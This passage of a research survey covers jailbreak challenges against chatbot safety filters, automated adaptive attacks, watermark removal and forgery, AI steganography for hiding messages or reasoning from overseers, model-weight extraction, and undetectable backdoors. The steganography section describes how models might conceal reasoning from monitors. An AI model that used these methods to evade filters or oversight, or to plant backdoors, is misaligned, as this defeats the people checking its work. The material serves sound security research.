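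A public challenge in 2025 went less well for the defense. It had 339 participants and eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters also increased computing by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percent.

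Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a replacement. One of its filters reads each answer together with its question, which makes it harder to disguise a forbidden exchange by splitting it into innocent-looking halves. A check that needs little computing screens all the traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges for closer examination. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The system refuses about 0.05 percent of requests in actual use and needs a fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that uses the full exchange filter alone.

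This is probably the best example of attacks leading to a better chatbot defense, because Anthropic built the second version after outsiders had beaten the first. The result is narrower than it may sound, though, because an attacker who got full answers to seven of the eight questions would count as having failed. In June 2026 the company still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026), but it acknowledged a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had prompted a US government response.

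These filters held up even though Goldwasser and her colleagues had proved that a filter weaker than its model can always be beaten. The filters in the 2025 re-evaluation did not hold up, and the difference is partly due to how they were tested. Nasr's automated attackers could see each filter's estimate of how likely an input was to be an attack, and they had as much computing power as they needed. They also had to make only one attack work at a time, while Anthropic's contestants had to find a strategy that worked for a whole list of questions on a few closely guarded subjects. Nobody seems to have published a test of both kinds of filter under the same rules, so it is hard to say how much better Anthropic's are.

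### How much effort a jailbreak takes

If every chatbot can be jailbroken eventually, testers learn more from measuring how long a jailbreak takes than from checking whether one is possible. The UK AI Security Institute measured this for two models that came out six months apart, and gave the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but seven hours is still only a day's work for an expert, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

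The institute's hours can't be compared with the 1,700 and 3,000 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's filters, because the institute measured how long skilled attackers took to succeed. Anthropic's figures are total hours for many people of varying skill, who mostly failed.

Studies from 2026 suggest that current models resist simple attacks very well but persistent ones less well. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested prompt injection on three models. A standard attack succeeded 0.9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and attacks the researchers designed by hand for the test succeeded only 3 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that attacks were now developing more slowly than defenses.

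Another study, *Adaptive Adversaries* by Jain, Hartmann and Li, casts doubt on that conclusion. Across 21 scenarios, language models acting as attackers succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on their first try, but between 8.3 and 19 percent of the time when they could read the target's replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. The target had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't detect the repeated probing. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, for much the same reason that image attacks have to be combined input by input.

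Similar models can have very different weak spots. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall in Jain's scenarios, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent against GPT-5.4. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness can also fall from one version of a model to the next, and advises companies to repeat their tests after every update. Its strongest automated attack worked on 11.5 percent of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and at most 6.1 percent of those to Fable 5. Every category of harm had some successful attacks, and the attacking model, working without a human expert, usually needed only one or two revisions.

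These percentages are far below the 90 percent or more in the 2025 re-evaluation. Some of the difference must come from better models, but the attackers also had only fifteen rounds, while Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves thousands of attempts. Low success rates by weak attackers misled designers in all four rounds.

### Can attacks be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that someone always has to tailor them to the defense. If that were still true, the shortage of experts would limit how many defenses anyone could test properly.

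In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the claim with language models. They started from more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed these down to 211 diverse defenses with published code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours. This left 51 working versions of defenses from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified ones from a course for students. The language model gets the paper and the code, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. Its attack can be scored automatically by checking whether the defended model misclassifies the images.

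In March 2025 the best AI agent broke 21 percent of the real defenses. In the final version, published that summer, Carlini and colleagues report that several agents together broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the student exercises. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on the real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79 percent, but Sonnet broke 13 percent of the real defenses and Opus 30 percent. The exercises had tidy code, while much of the difficulty with real defenses lies in understanding someone else's messy code. Human attackers had the same trouble. According to the 2019 guide, the team that re-tested the ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

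The models behind these figures are now well over a year old. *Claudini* (2026) used a more recent one, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it a harder task. It had to invent better general methods for attacking language models whose inner workings are open to inspection, rather than attack a single defense. Starting with 33 published methods, it wrote a new one, tested it and studied the result, repeating this cycle about a hundred times.

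One target was a safety filter that OpenAI had released. On dangerous requests that the AI hadn't seen while developing its attack, the best human method got past the filter 47.5 percent of the time, and the AI's best method 80 percent. That method came from the second of two independent attempts. The first produced a quite different method, which succeeded on 75 percent. The AI also developed methods on three unrelated models and tried them on the larger version of MetaSecAlign, one of the defenses that Nasr's team had broken. They succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method.

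Most of the gains came from combining and adjusting published ideas, and truly new ideas were rare. The AI did much worse when it started with only one of the 33 methods, even though it could search the internet for others. Tramèr and colleagues had also relied on known tools in 2020, carefully adjusting them to each defense.

The 2020 claim was therefore half right. Running the same attack on every defense still isn't enough, but a person no longer always has to tailor the attack. People still chose the 2025 agents' targets and decided what counted as success, and the agents failed on most of the real defenses.

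*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to survive an automated search of this kind before anyone takes it seriously. Some designers already run similar tests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) tests its defense with a second language model that reads each reply and revises its attack. Automation also removes part of the problem Carlini described in 2020, because designers no longer need months of spare time or an expert's training to attack their own work. They still have little to gain from breaking it, but a reviewer could now do so with a few days of computing time.

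## How have watermarks and hidden messages in AI output fared under attack?

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic began watermarking Claude's in August 2026. Attacking a watermark is easier than getting past a safety filter, because the attacker already has the text he wants and only has to change it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Attackers who reword the text thoroughly often succeed, but watermarks hold up much better when people copy text without trying to disguise it.

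### How a secret key marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the picks.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the program uses the preceding text and the key to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small amount δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. Suppose "overcast" and "gray" each have a 50 percent chance of being the next word. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 88 percent. But a red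 word that starts with a 99.9 percent chance keeps a 99.3 percent chance. The mark therefore builds up only where the probability is spread over several words, and researchers measure that spread as entropy.

To check a text, someone with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, G of them are green, and chance alone would make a share γ of them green, the detector's score is

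z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is how much the green count typically varies by chance. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. A text with 130 scores 4.24, which about one unmarked text in 90,000 would reach. If someone rewords it and G falls to 110, the score drops to 1.41, which about one unmarked text in 13 would reach.

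A longer sample gives stronger evidence of a watermark, as it did with the spread-spectrum marks of the 1990s. In the reworded text, 55 percent of the tokens are still green, and at that rate a 1,600-token text would score 4. Rewording that hides the mark in a short essay may therefore not hide it in a long report.

### Marks that keep the model's own probabilities

A green list slightly changes which words the model tends to use. Scott Aaronson's method for OpenAI avoids this, as Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, explain. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. If p is the token's probability, the program picks the token with the largest value of

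r^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "gray" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the program picks "gray". Averaged over all possible keys, each token is picked exactly as often as its probability. The picked tokens tend to have high values of r, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

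Aaronson's scheme is designed so that any single response is as good as an unmarked one. However, it reduces variety across responses, because the same key and prompt always produce the same answer unless the program adds another source of randomness.

In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced a watermark for AI-generated text. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text with any feasible amount of computing, even after seeing many responses. Users therefore can't notice any loss of quality, but the watermark isn't guaranteed to survive rewording.

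Google's SynthID-Text chooses tokens through a tournament. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and advances the higher-scoring candidate from each match. Google can set it to preserve the model's probabilities or to distort them a little for a stronger watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text.

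Nemecek and colleagues used two open models to test the setting that preserves the probabilities. A judging model showed almost no preference between watermarked and unwatermarked prose. On programming problems, the watermark made no measurable difference to one model's success rate and lowered the other's from 63.8 to 60.7 percent.

The watermark did little harm to the output but was hard to detect. With the detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, it caught 39 percent of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 percent of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Google also offers a trained detector, which may do better, but Nemecek and colleagues didn't test it.

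### Why a strong watermark may be impossible

In their proof, *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as copying or light editing.

Their argument begins with what the attacker wants. A student with a watermarked essay doesn't need the same essay without the mark. Any unmarked essay that would get the same grade will do. They assume that

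- the attacker can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original, and
- he can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of them in a row can take him from one good answer to practically any other.

The attacker changes a phrase in the essay, keeps the new version if it is no worse, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the original essay, and it doesn't depend on the watermark key because he never used it. The detector is therefore no more likely to flag his essay than one written by someone who has never used the model. A usable detector must rarely flag such essays, so the attacker almost always succeeds. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, he escapes about 99 percent of the time. Keeping the watermarking method secret doesn't help, since the attacker doesn't need to know it.

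When a question has only one good answer, any change to that answer makes it worse, but the model also has no choice of words in which to put a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three published text watermarks, using models much weaker than the models an attacker might want to copy from. The average score of green-list text fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and scores for the other two watermarks also fell below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals, at about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to become easier as models improve, because better models are also better at judging quality.

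### How defenders answer

Defenders of watermarking accept the proof but doubt that attackers can meet its assumptions. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of this kind for up to 1,000 steps. Language models then compared an attacked text with two possible originals and identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the attacked texts were still far from independent of their originals. Automatic judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best one scored 77 percent on a standard measure of agreement with people. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, or 10 percent counting only texts that human reviewers found as good as the original.

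The removal rates support the defenders more strongly than the test of origins does. A reworded essay can keep its topic and the order of its points, so that anyone could match it to the original, and still have too few green tokens to trigger the detector. The proof requires an attack to erase every trace of the original text, but a real attacker only has to get below the detector's threshold.

Asking another model to rewrite the text can work much better than making a long series of small edits. Milis and colleagues had a small open model rephrase texts that averaged about 360 tokens. This removed a one-key version of Aaronson's mark in 70 percent of cases and a green-list mark in 90 percent. However, they measured quality loss with software, and some of the rephrased texts might have failed the human review that Harel-Canada and colleagues used.

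In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best of several rewording tools removed SynthID-Text's watermark from only 14 percent of samples. The test counted the watermark as removed only if the detector's score fell below 0.5. If the score is the usual average of the tournament numbers, even unmarked text would score below 0.5 only about half the time, so the 14 percent probably understates how often the tool would evade a real detector.

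### Removing marks from AI images

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that pictures have far more room for a mark than text does, because a generator makes many more free choices in a picture than in a paragraph. Attackers have still been very successful at removing marks from pictures. In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a removal challenge, Erasing the Invisible, in the tradition of the BOWS contests. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The top five teams in each track removed the mark from at least 89 percent of the images on average, with little visible damage.

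*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes a contest with two tracks of 300 marked images each. In one track the contestants knew the type of watermark but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about it. They could submit images for scoring up to five times a day in each track. The detector's threshold was set to flag only one unmarked image in 1,000, which limits false accusations but makes a weakened mark easier to miss. The winners trained a neural network on pairs of images to suppress the traces left by one well-known mark. This worked without the secret settings, much as the BOWS-2 attackers had exploited patterns across many marked images.

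Later attacks need less expertise. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a new watermark to a picture can erase the old one. Removing a watermark is nearly the same task as adding one, since both involve finding a small change that alters the detector's answer without spoiling the picture. Any tool that embeds watermarks might therefore also be used to erase them.

*MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID-Image, the watermark Google puts on its own AI images, and used Gemini to check whether the watermark was still there after each attack. It withstood a simple attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The test used only 20 images, too few for a reliable removal rate, but it shows that the weakness extends to a commercial system whose detector the attackers could not inspect.

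### Checking Claude's watermark from outside

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the mark as a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite will remove the mark, that short or factual passages carry little of it, and that detecting it shows only that Claude was probably involved, either as the writer or as a heavy editor. Some users objected that the mark would spoil Claude's code, others that it could secretly identify them, and others that it was too easy to remove to be useful. More than 10,000 people bookmarked a removal tool within a week, although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

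Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't settle most of this dispute. Anthropic hasn't published the mark's settings or matching samples of marked and unmarked text. If it gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by checking which key fitted, and no outside test could detect that it was using separate keys. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about users. Publishing the settings would not reveal the key or make removal easier, because the attacks that work don't use them. It would also be consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

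In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a watermark without the key in the output of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. In a published test, a model copies some digits and then chooses one of four words. If a watermark is present, the digits should influence the choice. The test detected no watermark in any of ten setups.

Desyatirikov found a possible reason by altering an open model. SynthID-Text doesn't watermark a token if the tokens just before it have already appeared. If tokens in the user's prompt also count, copying digits from the prompt turns off the watermark where the test looks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

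A redesigned test did find a pattern in Fable that was missing from two Claude models Anthropic hadn't yet marked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some digits than for others. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he called the result inconclusive. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the likelier explanation, although an unmarked open model also showed a shift that large. Outsiders can therefore miss a watermark or detect one that isn't there, and failing to find one is weak evidence of its absence, just as a designer's failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence of its strength.

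### What European law demands

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with detectable marks that software can read. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

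Marks must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' systems. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as accurate detection under both "common alterations and adversarial attacks." By itself, that definition would require a strong watermark. But companies must meet the standard only as far as technically feasible, and they needn't use methods that nobody has developed yet. So in practice the law seems to require the best available weak watermark.

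The guidelines also exempt source code and very short outputs. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered and found that detection on it was close to random, but the exemption means this result isn't a breach.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies an approved way to comply, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The methods the code covers include digitally signed information attached to a file and an invisible watermark that is hard to remove, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, reports CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

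Public detection creates a new risk, because attackers can use the detector as well. Milis and colleagues measured how much this helps them against the one-key version of Aaronson's mark:

| Attack | No detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
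| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

An attacker learns little from a detector that outputs only yes or no, except when to stop. A detector that scores each token reveals much more and makes forgery practical, so someone could put a company's watermark on a defamatory text that its model never wrote. A single score for the whole text reveals almost as much, because an attacker can change one word at a time and see how the score changes, as in the sensitivity attacks on image watermarks.

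The Commission would prefer detectors that people can run on their own devices. This preference pushes companies toward the riskiest column of the table, because anyone with a complete copy of a detector can study how it scores each token.

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys, one public and one private, each influencing about half of the tokens. In a text with a genuine watermark, the two marks should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a mark strengthens only the public half, and the company can spot the imbalance. Almost all of the team's strongest forgeries passed the basic detector, but the imbalance test then caught most of them. Several members of the team work at Meta, whose own text watermark already uses two keys, so Meta has an interest in showing that a detector can safely be public.

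### A more modest use

AI image watermarks are repeating much of the history of copyright marks in the 1990s. Their designers have better tools, but contestants in removal contests still remove most marks without spoiling the picture. Text watermarking has gone through the same cycle of design and attack faster, and its designers now make more modest claims. Anthropic and Google both admit that rewriting can defeat their marks, whereas few sellers of copyright marks admitted such weaknesses in the days of StirMark.

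Weak marks can still be useful where people have little reason to remove them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-written text out of later models' training data, and to make cheating or mass-produced misinformation harder. For example, a detector that finds only half of the marked pages on the web can still be used to remove that half from a training set. These uses resemble radio monitoring, which the Cambridge group thought suitable for audio marks.

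Marks are much less suitable for accusing individuals. If a university checks 100,000 honest essays with a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent, it will accuse 1,000 innocent students. The green-list threshold of z = 4 reduces this to about three. But a threshold that strict would also miss more than nine in ten 400-token passages marked with SynthID-Text's gentler setting, assuming the scores in the test by Nemecek and colleagues are normally distributed with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. A detected mark can be good evidence that a model was involved if marks are hard to forge, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

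### Could AI systems hide messages from their overseers?

Watermarking is a special case of steganography, as Zhang and colleagues note. A watermark hides the message "this model wrote it" for the company to find, but word choice could also carry messages that the company would not want. Safety researchers are especially worried that AI agents working together might pass each other plans or secrets in harmless-looking messages. They also worry about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Overseers read it for signs of bad intentions, and a model might learn to hide part of it in innocent-looking sentences.

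Language models also remove an old obstacle to perfect hiding. Alice could never select photographs from exactly the distribution the warden expected, but a program that runs a language model can compute the exact probability of every possible next word. Christian Schroeder de Witt and his colleagues relied on these probabilities, but their method requires control of the program that picks the words, which a model doesn't normally have. A model would have to hide a message through what it writes, and a partner would have to know the code.

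In tests published by 2025, models had only a limited ability to hide messages in their output. Sumeet Motwani, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) that most models were poor at the skills this requires, though GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. Artur Zolkowski, David Lindner and colleagues tested newer models in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). Under ordinary conditions, these models couldn't pass even short messages without a monitor noticing. They sometimes succeeded when the researchers let them agree on a code beforehand and gave them space to work that the monitor couldn't see. They could also do some simple encoded reasoning, but could rarely disguise it as something else. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can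 do.

Training can also produce hidden reasoning by accident. In a 2025 experiment, Joey Skaf and colleagues penalized a model for using certain words in its written reasoning. The model substituted other words and kept solving the problems in the same way. It even replaced similar words that had never been penalized. Penalizing suspicious reasoning may therefore teach a model to disguise it.

European marking rules don't address this problem. The Commission's guidelines exempt a model's intermediate reasoning and messages between agents that no person sees, because the law is meant to stop people from being deceived about what they read.

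The rewording that destroys watermarks can also destroy hidden messages, which gives overseers an advantage. An overseer can have a second, trusted model paraphrase each message before delivery, as the wartime censor did when he changed "dead" to "deceased." In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that paraphrasing limited the best codes they could devise to about three bits per kilobyte of text. That rate leaves very little room to hide a chain of reasoning, but about 7,000 words could still carry a 128-bit cipher key.

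## What do cryptographers' own tools show about neural networks?

Fairoze's group got past chatbot filters without using cryptography, but other researchers have applied cryptographers' techniques directly to neural networks. Some have attacked networks as if they were ciphers, recovering all the weights of small networks but only one layer of a large commercial model. Others have used the kind of proof cryptographers use for ciphers to show that certain defenses of AI models can fail without anyone being able to tell. In principle, the proofs apply more broadly than the attacks, though most of them concern specially built models.

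### A network as a cipher

Companies often keep a model's weights secret and let customers see only its outputs for the inputs they submit. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) pointed out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that this puts a customer in the position of a cryptanalyst who can choose messages and see how the target encrypts them. A network's output f_θ(x) depends on its secret weights θ, just as a cipher's output E_k(x) depends on its secret key k. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack. Nobody designs networks to withstand it, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks turned out to be secure against it.

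Their attack works on networks whose neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network's output changes linearly with its input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly, and the size of the change reveals that neuron's weights.

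Suppose a network has two inputs, and one of its neurons contributes

5 · max(2x₁ + 6x₂ − 4, 0)

This neuron adds nothing on one side of the line 2x₁ + 6x₂ = 4, and on the other side it adds 10 to the output's slope in x₁ and 30 to its slope in x₂. The attacker measures the slopes on both sides by submitting pairs of nearly identical inputs, then subtracts one side's slopes from the other's. All the other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel, as the key does in differential cryptanalysis. That leaves 10 and 30, so the second weight is three times the first. The attacker can't tell whether the neuron is really 5 · max(2x₁ + 6x₂ − 4, 0) or 10 · max(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, 0), but this doesn't matter, because the two are equal for every input.

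To find such a boundary, the attacker picks a straight line through the possible inputs and compares the slope of the network's output at two points on it. If the slopes differ, some neuron switches between the two points, and the attacker can find where by repeatedly halving the interval. Once he has the first layer's weights, he can calculate that layer's output and attack the second layer in the same way, as a cryptanalyst strips off the rounds of a cipher. Neurons in deeper layers also create boundaries, but measurements there give inconsistent answers for the first layer, so the attacker can discard them.

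Carlini and colleagues copied a network of about 100,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They needed under an hour and about three million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

The slope changes by the same amount whether a neuron switches on or off at the boundary, so the attacker learns the neuron's weights but not whether to reverse all their signs. This made the 2020 attack impractical on larger networks, because the work it required generally grew exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs, as many as a 256-bit cipher has keys.

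Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found ways to determine the signs in polynomial time. They tested these on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Carlini, Shamir and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then attacked networks that reveal only their final choice, such as "cat," and not precise numerical outputs. They recovered every sign in a CIFAR-10 network correctly, but they started the test with some boundary points and directions that a real attacker would first have to find. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) have questioned whether this version runs in polynomial time.

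The first attacks also assumed that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons each contains. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes this assumption, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does so for convolutional networks, a common design for recognizing images. Kurian and Aysu proposed a special way of training the network, which they described as the first defense against this kind of extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presented an attack on that defense in November.

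### One layer of a commercial model

These methods don't carry over to large language models. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure a slope, and most language models are much larger, use smoother functions than ReLU and contain other kinds of components. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started with the last layer instead of the first.

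Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · (hidden state)

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model's width, h, is 4,096. Each output then contains 50,000 scores, but the model calculates them all from only 4,096 numbers. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. If an attacker collects outputs for different prompts, each of the first 4,096 will normally add new information, and every later one will be a combination of those. In linear algebra terms, the table of outputs has rank at most 4,096. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting how many outputs he collects before new ones stop adding information.

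The method gave the right width, to within one, for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768. Closer examination showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same outputs also let the attacker recover W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't in general recover W itself, because a model with last layer W·G and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of G would produce exactly the same scores.

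Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

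OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other options, preventing customers from adjusting the scores and seeing the probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding the probabilities completely would not stop the attack, because an attacker who can still adjust the scores can work out each one with about four queries.

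The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or less than 2 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers underneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper but recovers only the size of a bottleneck there, not the weights. People can also imitate a commercial model by training another model on its answers, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction is a greater threat than that.

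### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A customer who receives a complete model, including its weights, may still not trust whoever trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and keeps the key. It can then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

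They call a backdoor undetectable if the company can use its key to turn any input x into a very similar x′ that gets the opposite answer, and no efficient program without the key can distinguish the model from one that the company trained honestly.

They first show how to put a backdoor in any model by adding a check for a digital signature. The altered model treats one part of the application as a possible signature on the rest, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. Only the company can produce valid signatures, so the bank will never come across one by testing the model. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on this assumption. An expert who examined the model's weights might see the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggered it.

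Their other main construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that begins with lists of random numbers g₁, g₂ and so on, and classifies an input x by whether this sum is positive or negative:

sum over i of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training changes only the weights wᵢ. The company trains them honestly but tampers with the random numbers. In a simplified version of the attack, it picks a secret s and chooses every gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to x then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The whole sum therefore changes sign, and the loan is approved.

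The tampered numbers still look random. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems like those that many post-quantum schemes rely on. The proof assumes these problems are hard for general lattices, so the quantum algorithm that Claude models found in November for more structured lattices doesn't undermine it.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. If a training method has such a backdoor, even a network that seems robust might have an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from one that is robust.

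The lattice construction's backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

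Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage and works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers, such as the brightness values in a picture. The trainer first chooses a secret change z, then generates a table that almost cancels it. Adding z to any input makes the input very different but hardly affects the output.

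Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find a change that works nearly as well. The tampered table follows almost the same probability distribution as an untampered one, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could do little better than chance. An honest trainer could use the same trick to prove ownership of a model by revealing a z that nobody else could have found.

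Two papers from May 2026 target more practical image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) hides a backdoor in an already trained classifier, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports one that survives several common defenses. Both offer weaker guarantees of undetectability than the July construction.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

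Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, present a method for removing backdoors from models without first checking for them. The method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

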